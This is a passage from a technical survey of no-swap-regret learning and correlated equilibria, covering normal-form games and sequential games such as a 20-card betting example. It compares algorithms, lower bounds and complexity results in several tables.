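|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Peng, with restarts | √n (N log N)^(3/4) T^(1/4) log T | Swap | √(TN log N) · log T against an adversary, for large T |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, pair method | n log N log⁴T | Internal | Adds √(T log N) against an adversary |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, Blum–Mansour | nN⁴ log N log⁴T | Swap | Needs a similar adaptive learning rate |
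| Anagnostides and colleagues, barrier | nN^(5/2) log T | Swap | Adds √(TN log N) against an adversary |
| *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* | nN^(5/2) log T | Swap | Square-root dependence on corruption |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues, unknown scale | Un^(3/2)N^(5/2) log T | Swap | Not robust to corruption |

### Below log T

The log T factor in the barrier method comes from the barrier itself, which can take values of order N log T when probabilities are as small as 1/T. Taira Tsuchiya later improved on this factor. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives Tsuchiya's swap-regret bound as order nN²√(log N log T).

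In 2026, two groups removed the dependence on T from bounds on external regret. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, prove a bound of order n²¹ log⁴N, and Abbadi and colleagues independently prove one of order n³ log²N. With two players, ten actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the second bound is about 37,000 for any number of rounds.

Both methods predict the next loss from a longer history. Predicting that the last loss will repeat leaves an error equal to the latest change in the loss. A prediction based on more rounds can leave an error that depends on higher-order differences (changes of changes, and so on) of order n or n + 1, where n is the number of players. In Abbadi and colleagues' proof, each increase in order either gives a term that is already controlled or brings in a player who has not yet appeared. Once all n players have appeared,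 no uncontrolled terms remain.

Used without modification, such a prediction could amplify oscillations by a factor of 2ⁿ. Both methods avoid this by discounting older rounds, which in Liu and colleagues' version reduces the factor to at most e (about 2.7). They also enlarge the strategy set so that the proof uses the larger of the regret and zero, which prevents negative regrets from offsetting positive ones.

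This last device is unnecessary for swap regret, which is never negative. But neither group extends its result to swap regret, and Abbadi and colleagues list bounded swap regret as an open problem. The best known rates in self-play are therefore 1/T for coarse correlated equilibrium and √(log T)/T for correlated equilibrium.

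## Why the reductions do not carry over to sequential games

All the bounds so far depend on N, the number of actions. In a normal-form game, N is no larger than the game's description, because the payoff table lists every action. A sequential game, also called an extensive-form game, has a much shorter description, a tree of moves that may include chance events such as card deals, and players may not see everything that has happened. Poker, chess and sequential auctions are examples. The reductions still apply if we count each complete plan for playing the game as one action, but the number of plans can be exponential in the size of the tree.

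Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) note in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that the standard algorithms for correlated equilibrium need the number of pure strategies to be polynomial in the length of the game's description. Routing games also fail this condition, since a road network can have exponentially many routes.

### A strategy as a vector

*Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2023) uses a small tree as an example. A player starts at decision point A and chooses action 1 or 2. After action 1, the player reaches either B, with actions 3 and 4, or C, with actions 5 and 6. After action 2, the player reaches D, with actions 7, 8 and 9. A decision point can cover several nodes of the tree if the player cannot tell them apart, for instance because they differ only in an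 opponent's hidden card.

A pure strategy assigns an action to every decision point, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Many of these differ only at points that the player's earlier choice rules out. For example, a player who chooses 2 at A never reaches B or C. Removing these duplicates leaves seven pure strategies, four that begin with action 1 and three that begin with action 2.

The vector for a strategy has one entry for each of the nine actions. Each entry is the product of the player's own probabilities along the path to that action. If the player chooses 1 with probability 0.6, and then 3 at B with probability 0.5, the entry for action 3 is 0.3. The entries are non-negative and satisfy one equation per decision point:

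x(1) + x(2) = 1

x(3) + x(4) = x(1)

x(5) + x(6) = x(1)

x(7) + x(8) + x(9) = x(2)

The vector has length d = 9 here. The vectors that satisfy the equations form a convex set whose corners are the pure strategies. The products make the expected loss linear in the vector, because the probability of reaching a given end of the game is one entry of the vector times a factor that depends only on chance and the other players.

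### Twenty cards, a million plans

Suppose a player draws one of 20 equally likely cards and then bets or folds. This is a Bayesian game, in which players receive private information before they act. It has 20 decision points with two actions each, and a plan specifies an action for every card, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans. But 20 numbers are enough to describe any strategy, namely the probabilities of betting with each card. (The vector defined above would also list the probabilities of folding.) Each extra card adds one number to this description and doubles the number of plans.

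How fast the number of plans grows depends on the shape of the tree. If the 20 decision points came one after another and folding at any of them ended the game, there would be only 21 distinct plans. But *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* describes exponential growth as typical.

External regret remains easy to minimise. A plan's loss is the average, over the cards, of the loss from the action it names for each card, so a learner can run a separate external-regret algorithm for each card, as Fujii (2023) points out in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*. In a general tree, counterfactual regret minimisation runs one such algorithm at every decision point. It assigns each action the expected loss that follows from it under the learner's current strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players make the moves leading to that point.

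With exponential weights for each card, 35 rounds are enough to reduce average external regret to 0.1. For a general tree with m nodes, the best guarantee that Daskalakis and colleagues list requires on the order of m/ε² rounds.

### Swaps that depend on the whole plan

Swap regret does not split up by card in this way, because a function from plans to plans can use what a plan says about one card to decide what to do with another. Correlated equilibrium allows the same deviations. The mediator recommends a whole plan to each player before the game starts, so players also learn what they would have been told with other cards. Researchers call this a normal-form correlated equilibrium, to distinguish it from weaker concepts for sequential games. (Computing one by any method, as opposed to learning one, is a separate problem, and Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form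 Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, prove that it is no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium.)

An example from Fujii shows how much the other recommendations can reveal. Player 1 draws a red or a black card, which has no effect on the payoffs. Both players then choose left or right, and player 1 scores 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Player 2 always scores 0. The mediator picks one of these rows with equal probability:

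| Player 1 with red | Player 1 with black | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left |
| Right | Right | Left |
| Left | Right | Right |
| Right | Left | Right |

If player 1 looks only at the recommendation for the card in hand, player 2 is equally likely to go left or right whatever that recommendation is, so player 1 scores 1/2 on average and cannot do better. Together, the two recommendations reveal player 2's choice, which is left if they agree and right if they differ. Player 1 can therefore score 1 every time by using both.

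This rules out the shortcut of running Blum and Mansour's reduction separately for each card. That would be fast and would remove any gain from rules that treat each card on its own, but in this example it would leave a possible gain of 1/2.

### Running the reductions on plans

To cover all swaps, the reductions must treat each whole plan as an action. With 20 cards, Blum and Mansour's reduction needs a million base learners, each choosing among a million plans. Reaching an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 730 million rounds, and solving exactly for the stationary distribution takes about 10¹⁸ operations in each round.

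The tree structure helps a little. Each base learner faces an ordinary external-regret problem, so it can work card by card and store 20 probabilities instead of a million. This also replaces ln N in the regret bound with ln 2, which reduces the number of rounds to about 36 million. Fujii proves a bound of the same order. But each plan still needs its own base learner, and each extra card still doubles the number of rounds. A full deck of 52 cards would require about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds.

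These figures are upper bounds, and the earlier lower bounds do not show that so many rounds are necessary. The adversaries in those proofs can set the loss of every action separately, but here two numbers per card determine the losses of all million plans. Daskalakis and colleagues identify this restriction as the main difficulty in extending the lower bounds to sequential games.

Stoltz and Lugosi's pair method needs few rounds but too much computation in each. Its bound depends on ln N, which is only about 14, so about 1,400 rounds are enough for an average internal regret of 0.1. But in every round the base learner has to assign a weight to each of about 10¹² pairs of plans.

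The guarantee would also be nearly useless, because a learner that plays uniformly at random, without learning anything, already has an average internal regret of at most 1/N. With 20 cards that is less than one millionth, about 100,000 times smaller than the pair method's target of 0.1. Suppose that betting always has loss 0 and folding always has loss 1. The uniform learner then loses 1/2 per round on average, while always betting would have lost nothing, so its average external and swap regret are both 1/2.

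Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the number of pure strategies, N, is exponential, any internal-regret guarantee of 1/N or more is "vacuous", and they credit the observation to Fujii. The pair method would need more than N² ln N rounds to guarantee less than 1/N, or about 1.5 × 10¹³ rounds with 20 cards. Fujii adds that a target ε this small makes the problem easy in a different sense, because an algorithm allowed time polynomial in 1/ε then has time polynomial in N, which is enough to list every plan.

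The table compares the methods for 20 cards and a target of 0.1, using the exponential form of exponential weights throughout.

| Method | Deviations covered | Weights stored | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights for each card | Switching to one fixed plan | 40 | 35 |
| Blum and Mansour for each card | Swaps that treat each card on its own | 80 | 70 |
| Pair method over plans | Replacing one plan with another | 10¹² | 1,400 |
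| Blum and Mansour over plans | All swaps | 10¹² | 730 million |
| The same, with base learners working card by card | All swaps | 21 million | 36 million |

### Short vectors make swaps nonlinear

A learner could try to avoid listing the plans by applying Gordon, Greenwald and Marks's template directly to the short vectors and playing a fixed point of some map φ in each round. This works in a normal-form game because every swap is a linear map. The probability simplex has N corners, none of which is a weighted combination of the others, so a linear map can send each corner to any chosen point.

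The strategies for 20 cards form a 20-dimensional cube with about a million corners. A linear map (with a constant term allowed) is determined by where it sends 21 suitably chosen corners, so most swaps of the corners are not linear. A learner therefore has to choose between keeping the vectors short and making every swap linear, which requires long vectors.

The profitable swap in Fujii's example is one of the nonlinear ones. Let x₁ be 1 if the plan says left with a red card and 0 if it says right, and define x₂ in the same way for black. The swap replaces both entries with

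1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂

which is 1 when the recommendations agree and 0 when they differ. No linear formula can do this. For a linear function, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the values at (0,1) and (1,0), but here the sums are 2 and 0.

Suppose the learner must output a single point of the cube, which gives a probability for each card, and randomises independently across cards. The expected value of x₁x₂ is then the product of the two probabilities. A fixed point of Fujii's swap has the same probability p for both cards, with p = 1 − 2p + 2p², so p is 1/2 or 1. This equation is easy to solve, but with 20 cards a map of degree two gives 20 quadratic equations in 20 unknowns.

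Zhang and colleagues' results imply that there is probably no fast way to find such fixed points in general. They prove that minimising regret is PPAD-hard, that is, at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for learners that output a point of the cube, even if the deviations have degree two. The proof starts from generalised circuits, which are networks of arithmetic gates whose outputs can feed back into inputs. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. Low-degree maps on the cube can simulate the gates, so an approximate fixed point of the right map gives such values. By Hazan and Kale's argument, any efficient low-regret learner could be used to find that fixed point.

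The theorem is about average regret of order 1/√n, where n is the number of decision points, so it does not rule out efficient learners that aim for constant average regret. It also assumes an adversary that sees the learner's strategy before choosing the losses.

### Why distributions over plans escape the hardness result

A learner that outputs a probability distribution over plans needs only a fixed point in expectation, which is a distribution under which the average of φ(x) equals the average of x. This condition is linear in the plans' unknown probabilities, even if φ is quadratic. As before, averaging over the iterates of φ gives an approximate solution. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), so even very accurate solutions can be computed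 efficiently.

The form of the output matters because replacing a distribution over plans with independent randomisation at each decision point can change the effect of a nonlinear swap. This can happen even though, by a theorem of Harold Kuhn, players who never forget what they knew can always make such a replacement without changing the probability of any outcome.

A player in Fujii's game could choose left with both cards half the time and right with both cards otherwise, or could toss a separate coin for each card. Either way, the player goes left with probability 1/2 whichever card they draw, so the expected loss is the same against any opponent. Fujii's swap turns every plan in the first distribution into "left with both cards". It turns the second distribution into "left with both" half the time and "right with both" the other half, so the probability of going left with each card is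 still 1/2. Of the two, only the second distribution is a fixed point in expectation. A learner that outputs distributions can therefore look for a solution among many distributions with the same average.

This removes the need for exact fixed points, but the template still needs a base learner to choose φ. A base learner can handle a map of degree two on 20 cards, which has 4,220 coefficients. An arbitrary swap has no short formula, so writing one down means listing a new plan for each of the million plans, about 21 million bits in all. For 100 cards, the list would be too long for any computer to store.

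### The benchmark from normal-form games

Farina and Pipis describe it as a major open problem whether learners can minimise swap regret in sequential games as efficiently as in normal-form games. Blum and Mansour's normal-form result meets four separate requirements at once:

1. **All swap deviations.** The guarantee covers every function from pure strategies to pure strategies. Counterfactual regret minimisation covers only constant functions, and running Blum and Mansour's reduction for each card covers only swaps that treat each card on its own.
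2. **Polynomial time per round.** The computation in each round is polynomial in the size of the game. For a sequential game, this means the size of the tree, so time polynomial in the number of plans is not enough.
3. **Polynomially many rounds.** The number of rounds needed for an average swap regret of ε is polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. A number of rounds that is polynomial for each fixed ε, but with an exponent that grows as ε shrinks, does not qualify.
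4. **Validity against any opponent.** The guarantee holds for every sequence of losses, including losses that an adversary chooses in response to the learner's strategy. An algorithm that works only when all players use it, or one that computes an equilibrium for them centrally, solves a different problem.

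## How sequential-game algorithms compare with the normal-form guarantee

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2024 that no algorithm for sequential games can meet all four requirements, so every existing algorithm fails to meet at least one. For most, the guarantee covers only some deviations. The tree-based reduction covers every deviation but needs too many rounds when ε is small. Other results drop the adversary and assume that all players use the same algorithm, or that one computer sees the whole game.

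### Trigger deviations

Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced the extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 2008. In this equilibrium, the mediator still draws a whole plan for each player, but limits what players learn by revealing each recommended action only when the player reaches the decision point where it applies. A player who disobeys gets no further recommendations.

The matching deviations, called trigger deviations, have the form "if told to play this action at this decision point, stop following the plan and do the following instead". In the small tree from the previous section, one example is "if told to play 1 at A, play 2 instead, and then 8 at D". Under this deviation, a player told to play 2 at A keeps following the plan.

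Each action in the tree has one trigger, and the replacement is an ordinary strategy for the part of the tree that starts at the trigger's decision point, so an external-regret algorithm can choose it. Andrea Celli and colleagues gave the first learning algorithm of this kind in 2020, and Farina, Celli and colleagues simplified it in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022). In their version, one base learner per trigger chooses the replacement strategy, and another learner divides weight among the triggers. The weighted average of these deviations is a linear map on strategy vectors, and the player plays its fixed point, as in Gordon, Greenwald and Marks's template. The player can find this point by working down from the top of the tree and computing a small stationary distribution at each decision point. Daskalakis and colleagues list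 a guarantee of order m²/ε² rounds for a tree with m nodes.

Late recommendations hide information that a player could use. Take Fujii's game again, in which player 1 draws a red or black card and wants to match player 2's action, but let the mediator pick one of these two rows with equal probability:

| Player 1 with red | Player 1 with black | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Right | Right |

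When player 1 has a red card, the recommendation is always "left", so player 1 learns nothing from it and scores 1/2 on average. No trigger deviation does better, so this is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. But a player who sees the whole plan can look up the recommendation for a black card, which always matches player 2's action. Player 1 can then play that action with the red card too and score 1 every time.

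### Linear swaps

Following the black card's recommendation with both cards is a linear deviation. If x₁ is 1 when the plan is to play left with red and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is the same for black, the deviation maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Linear swap regret covers all linear maps from the strategy set to itself, including every trigger deviation. A distribution is a linear correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by applying such a map, and the example above is not one.

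Farina and Pipis gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear swap regret in sequential games. It also follows the template, and the difficulty lies in the base learner, which may only choose maps that turn every plan into a valid strategy. With 20 cards, a linear map has 20 rows of 21 coefficients. Each row computes the probability of betting with one card as

c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₀x₂₀

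where xᵢ is 1 if the plan bets with card i and 0 otherwise. The result has to lie between 0 and 1 for all 2²⁰ plans. But the sum is largest for the plan that bets exactly where the coefficients are positive, and smallest for the plan that bets exactly where they are negative. Two conditions per row are therefore enough: c plus all the positive coefficients is at most 1, and c plus all the negative ones is at least 0.

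Farina and Pipis prove that polynomially many linear constraints also suffice for any tree. The base learner can then run a standard external-regret algorithm on the set of allowed matrices, and the player finds the fixed point by solving a linear program. The number of rounds is polynomial in d and proportional to 1/ε².

### Asking the mediator more questions

In the card game, a linear deviation lets the player look up one entry in the plan. Given the card in hand, the player chooses which card to look up, possibly at random, and acts based on the plan's entry for that card. In Fujii's original four-row example, one lookup does not improve the score, but two raise it from 1/2 to 1.

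Zhang and colleagues extend the guarantee to players who can ask k questions. In a general tree, the player can consult k mediators at any time, and each mediator answers questions along a single line of play. The guarantee covers linear swap regret when k = 1 and full swap regret when k = d.

Choosing such a deviation is a sequential decision problem. For each card in hand, the base learner decides which card to ask about first, which to ask about next after each answer, and finally what to play. It can solve this with counterfactual regret minimisation. With 20 cards, the decision tree has 1,600 end points for k = 1, about 61,000 for k = 2 and 2.2 million for k = 3. In general, the algorithm needs d^(O(k))/ε² rounds and d^(O(k))/ε time per round, so both are polynomial for any fixed k. The algorithm averages the iterates of the deviation instead of computing an exact fixed point.

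The same algorithm handles polynomial deviations. A result on Boolean functions implies that a player can evaluate any degree-k polynomial that takes only the values 0 and 1 on the plans by asking at most 2k³ questions, which is 16 for degree two. In a Bayesian game with two actions per card, the number of rounds for degree k is d^(O(k³))/ε². In deeper trees, the exponent also grows with the cube of the depth. The number of rounds is quasipolynomial, slightly more than polynomial, if the tree is balanced so that its depth is polylogarithmic in d. Zhang and colleagues write that they had expected even degree two to be hard.

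### All swaps at a fixed accuracy

The tree-based reduction by Dagan and colleagues and by Peng and Rubinstein covers all swaps. It needs only an external-regret algorithm for the game, so each round takes polynomial time. The logarithm of the number of plans is at most of order d, so the number of rounds is bounded by d^(Õ(1/ε)), which is polynomial in d only when ε is fixed.

In the card game, the number of rounds needed does not depend on the number of cards. This is because the reduction's guarantee depends on the game only through the external-regret algorithm's bound on average regret, and an algorithm that works card by card has the same bound for 20 cards as for 52. The table compares this reduction with Blum and Mansour's reduction over whole plans, also with base learners that work card by card.

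| ε | Tree-based reduction, any number of cards | Blum and Mansour, 20 cards | Blum and Mansour, 52 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 1.5 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.25 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5.8 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10³⁶ | 36 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

For a full deck, the tree-based reduction is practical at ε = 0.5, while Blum and Mansour's is far from practical. Neither is practical at ε = 0.1, where the tree-based reduction needs fewer rounds than Blum and Mansour's only with 117 or more cards.

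### Why the number of rounds cannot be polynomial

Daskalakis and colleagues show that no cleverer algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. For arbitrarily large trees with m end points, they construct an oblivious adversary that keeps the expected average swap regret of every learner at ε or more for

exp(Ω(min{m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}))

rounds. The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power. When ε is m^(−3/7), the two terms are equal, and the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial in m and 1/ε.

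Because the exponents are small, this result describes asymptotic growth. Ignoring constants, a tree with 10¹⁴ end points and an ε of one in a million gives a bound of only e¹⁰, or about 22,000 rounds. A large gap also remains between this bound and the d^(Õ(1/ε)) rounds of the tree-based reduction.

The proof adapts Dagan and colleagues' lower bound for normal-form games, in which the adversary rewards one of a very large number of actions at a time. To keep the rewards linear in the short strategy vector, Daskalakis and colleagues use random strings of signs. The learner first picks one of g groups, the environment then picks one of n positions, and the learner answers plus or minus. A plan therefore consists of a group and a string of n signs.

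The adversary draws a random string of n signs for each action in the normal-form construction. To reward an action, it gives every plan in the same group a reward equal to the number of signs that match the action's string minus the number that differ, all divided by n. A plan that matches the string exactly earns 1. A plan with an unrelated random string earns about 0, with a typical error of 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000. Exponentially many random strings can all score near 0 against each other, so a small tree can simulate a normal-form game with exponentially many actions.

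The learner has options that the imitated game lacks, because it can play a string that partly matches several of the adversary's. For example, taking the majority sign of three random strings at each position gives a string that earns about 1/2 against each. But the adversary goes through the strings of each group in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one, so matching earlier strings earns nothing more. The learner also cannot match strings it has not yet seen. Playing a blend therefore earns about as much as playing the most recent string it matches with some probability and a useless action otherwise. The imitated game allows that option too, so its lower bound also holds here, up to small errors.

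This construction depends on the learner's initial choice of a group, so the bound does not cover the card game or other Bayesian games with a single move. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether polynomially many rounds are enough in those games. Anagnostides and colleagues note in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that Fishelson and colleagues used the bound outside games, to prove an exponential lower bound for calibrated forecasting in high dimensions.

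### Finding an equilibrium without an adversary

This adversary is unlikely to resemble any real learner, so the lower bound leaves open whether play converges quickly when everyone uses the same algorithm. Play can converge quickly to weaker equilibria. In self-play, the linear-swap-regret algorithm in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) produces average play within order log T / T of an extensive-form correlated equilibrium.

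The same paper credits Mai (2026) with a bound on full swap regret in normal-form self-play that does not grow with T. This settles the question that Abbadi and colleagues left open and improves on Tsuchiya's √(log T) bound. But these full-swap bounds are polynomial in the number of actions, so treating each whole plan as an action can take exponential time.

A central algorithm with access to the whole game does not have to learn. Whether it can compute a correlated equilibrium of a sequential game in polynomial time was still open in November 2026. Cheval and colleagues showed that the problem is in PPAD, and so no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm starts with an approximate Nash equilibrium, rewrites it as a mixture of a few combinations of plans, then solves a linear program for probabilities that make the mixture an exact correlated equilibrium. For two players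 with 20 cards and two actions per card, 441 of the about 10¹² pairs of plans are enough.

Cheval and colleagues also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the output has to be about this small. In their construction, chance picks either a normal-form game or a matching game, in which each player names one of M labels. Player 1 wins if the labels agree and player 2 wins if they differ. The players choose their labels one binary digit at a time, and play stops at the first disagreement, so the tree has about 3M end points instead of M². In a correlated equilibrium, neither player's plan can reveal anything about the other's label, which requires at least M² pairs of plans. If the output may contain only slightly more pairs than that, the players' actions in the normal-form game must be nearly independent, and a correlated equilibrium with independent actions is a Nash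 equilibrium.

This argument depends on the limit on the output, and nobody has proved hardness for sequential games without it. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a broader class of games in which each player chooses a point in a polytope. The proof starts with a game in which the first player chooses x to match the second player's point y, and the second chooses y to match f(x) for a given function f. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x must be an average of values of f at other recommended points. A set of points with this property is called a fixed set, and finding a small and accurate one is as hard as finding a fixed point of f. The accuracy matters because iterating f gives a fixed set with error ε and only about 1/ε points.

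Anagnostides and colleagues report that a correlated equilibrium can be computed efficiently in finite-horizon Markov games (where play moves between a limited number of states) if the number of players is fixed. But finding the best correlated equilibrium is much harder in sequential games than in normal-form games, where a linear program finds it. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proves that deciding whether any equilibrium exceeds a given total payoff is PSPACE-hard, and Cheval and colleagues cite a later proof that it is EXPTIME-hard.

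### General convex strategy sets

Linear swap regret is also defined for any convex strategy set in d dimensions. On the probability simplex it equals swap regret, and Blum and Mansour's bound is of order √(Td log d). For other sets, running continuous exponential weights over all linear maps gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, but takes too much computation.

Daskalakis, Farina, Fishelson and colleagues found the first polynomial-time algorithm, presented at the 2025 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing. It works with a larger set of candidate maps, some of which may send points outside the strategy set. Given a candidate, it finds either a fixed point inside the strategy set or a point that the map sends outside, which it uses to narrow the search. Its regret is of order d⁴√T, and it must run the slow ellipsoid algorithm every round.

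Anagnostides and colleagues reduce this to order d√T with their approachability algorithm, which builds on work by Andrey Bernstein and Nahum Shimkin. After each round, the learner records a table of the products ℓₜ(i)xₜ(j), where xₜ is its strategy vector, along with the loss vector itself. The regret against any linear map depends only on the sum of these tables. The learner wants the average table to approach a target set, which consists of tables where the strategy is a best response to the loss, and averages of such tables. No map can improve on a best response, so no linear map has positive regret on the target set. Each round has four steps:

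1. The learner adds up the differences between its past tables and the target tables chosen in those rounds. Call the sum U.
2. It solves a zero-sum game in which it chooses x and an imaginary opponent chooses ℓ. The learner pays the inner product of U with the table for ℓ and x.
3. It plays its own strategy from the solution and sees the true loss.
4. It takes the imaginary opponent's loss and a best response to it, and uses their table as the new target.

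Let V be the value of the zero-sum game. The inner product of U with the actual table is at most V, whatever the loss, and its inner product with the target table is at least V. The new difference therefore has an inner product of at most zero with U. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of U then grows by at most a fixed amount per round, so after T rounds its length is at most of order √T.

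The regret this gives depends on the shape of the strategy set, because a long, thin set allows linear maps with very large entries. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore change coordinates before the first round. They take the convex hull of the set and its mirror image, find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside, and stretch the space so that this ellipsoid becomes a unit ball. The tables and the maps then each have length of order √d, which gives the bound of d√T.

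Finding this ellipsoid is the computationally demanding part. There is a polynomial-time method for explicitly represented polytopes, but not for sets that the learner can access only through an optimisation oracle. The learner has to find the ellipsoid only once, and the paper's running time excludes this step. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can reach the same regret without computationally demanding preprocessing.

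With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the approachability algorithm needs 40,000 rounds, the 2025 algorithm needs 2.6 trillion, and the simplex bound corresponds to about 6,000.

The factor of d is unavoidable for some strategy sets. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d√T for T at least of order d⁴. Their strategy set has two parts, the second of which is a cube. The adversary makes the learner visit many corners of the first part, and a linear map can assign each corner a different point in the cube. This gives about d² pairs of a corner and a cube coordinate, with roughly T/d² rounds each. Because the losses are random, the best map can reduce the loss by about √(T/d²) on each pair, for a total of order d√T. The simplex has no such second part, so its rate can be lower.

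### Resistance to manipulation without full swap regret

Low swap regret also protects a learner against a strategic opponent. In sequential games, this protection requires a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium does. Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Mansour and colleagues identified the right condition, low "profile swap regret", in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025).

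Profile swap regret is defined using the average of the tables ℓₜ(i)xₜ(j), where the loss vector ℓₜ represents the opponent's strategy. The opponent's payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so this average determines how much the opponent earned. Many histories can have the same average. Profile swap regret is the smallest regret among these histories, comparing the learner's loss in each round with that of the best response to that round's loss vector.

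If profile swap regret is zero, there is a history with the same average table in which the learner always plays a best response. The opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value in any round of that history. Its average payoff is the same in the real game, so that payoff cannot exceed the Stackelberg value either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that low profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient for protection against manipulation, and they give efficient algorithms that achieve it.

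Fujii's four-row example shows how much weaker this condition is than low swap regret. Suppose the learner cycles through the four plans while the opponent plays left, left, right, right. The learner's average swap regret is 1/2, because it could have matched the opponent every time. But with either card, the learner's action is independent of the opponent's, so the average table is the same as if both had tossed coins in every round. Every plan is a best response to a coin toss, so the profile swap regret is zero and the opponent gains nothing from the pattern.

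Profile swap regret is never smaller than linear swap regret, because no linear map can improve on the best responses used to define profile swap regret. It is never larger than full swap regret, because grouping the rounds by the plan played gives one of the histories allowed in that definition. All three are equal in a normal-form game, so a single algorithm gives both correlated equilibrium and protection. The approachability algorithm moves the average table towards the tables with zero profile swap regret, so it controls both linear and profile swap regret.

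### Scores against the benchmark

The table shows how well each result meets the four requirements, with the normal-form guarantee in the first row. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the game or in d and, for the number of rounds, in 1/ε as well.

| Result | Deviations covered | Polynomial time per round | Polynomially many rounds | Any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour, normal-form games | All swaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
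| Blum and Mansour over whole plans | All swaps | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farina, Celli and colleagues | Trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farina and Pipis | Linear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, k mediators | Between linear and all swaps | For fixed k | For fixed k | Yes |
| Tree-based reduction | All swaps | Yes | Only for fixed ε | Yes |
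| Continuous exponential weights, convex sets | Linear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daskalakis, Farina, Fishelson and colleagues, convex sets | Linear | Yes | Yes, d⁸/ε² | Yes |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, convex sets | Linear, plus low profile swap regret | Yes, after preprocessing | Yes, d²/ε² | Yes |
| Cheval and colleagues, central computation | All swaps | No polynomial-time algorithm known | Does not apply | No |
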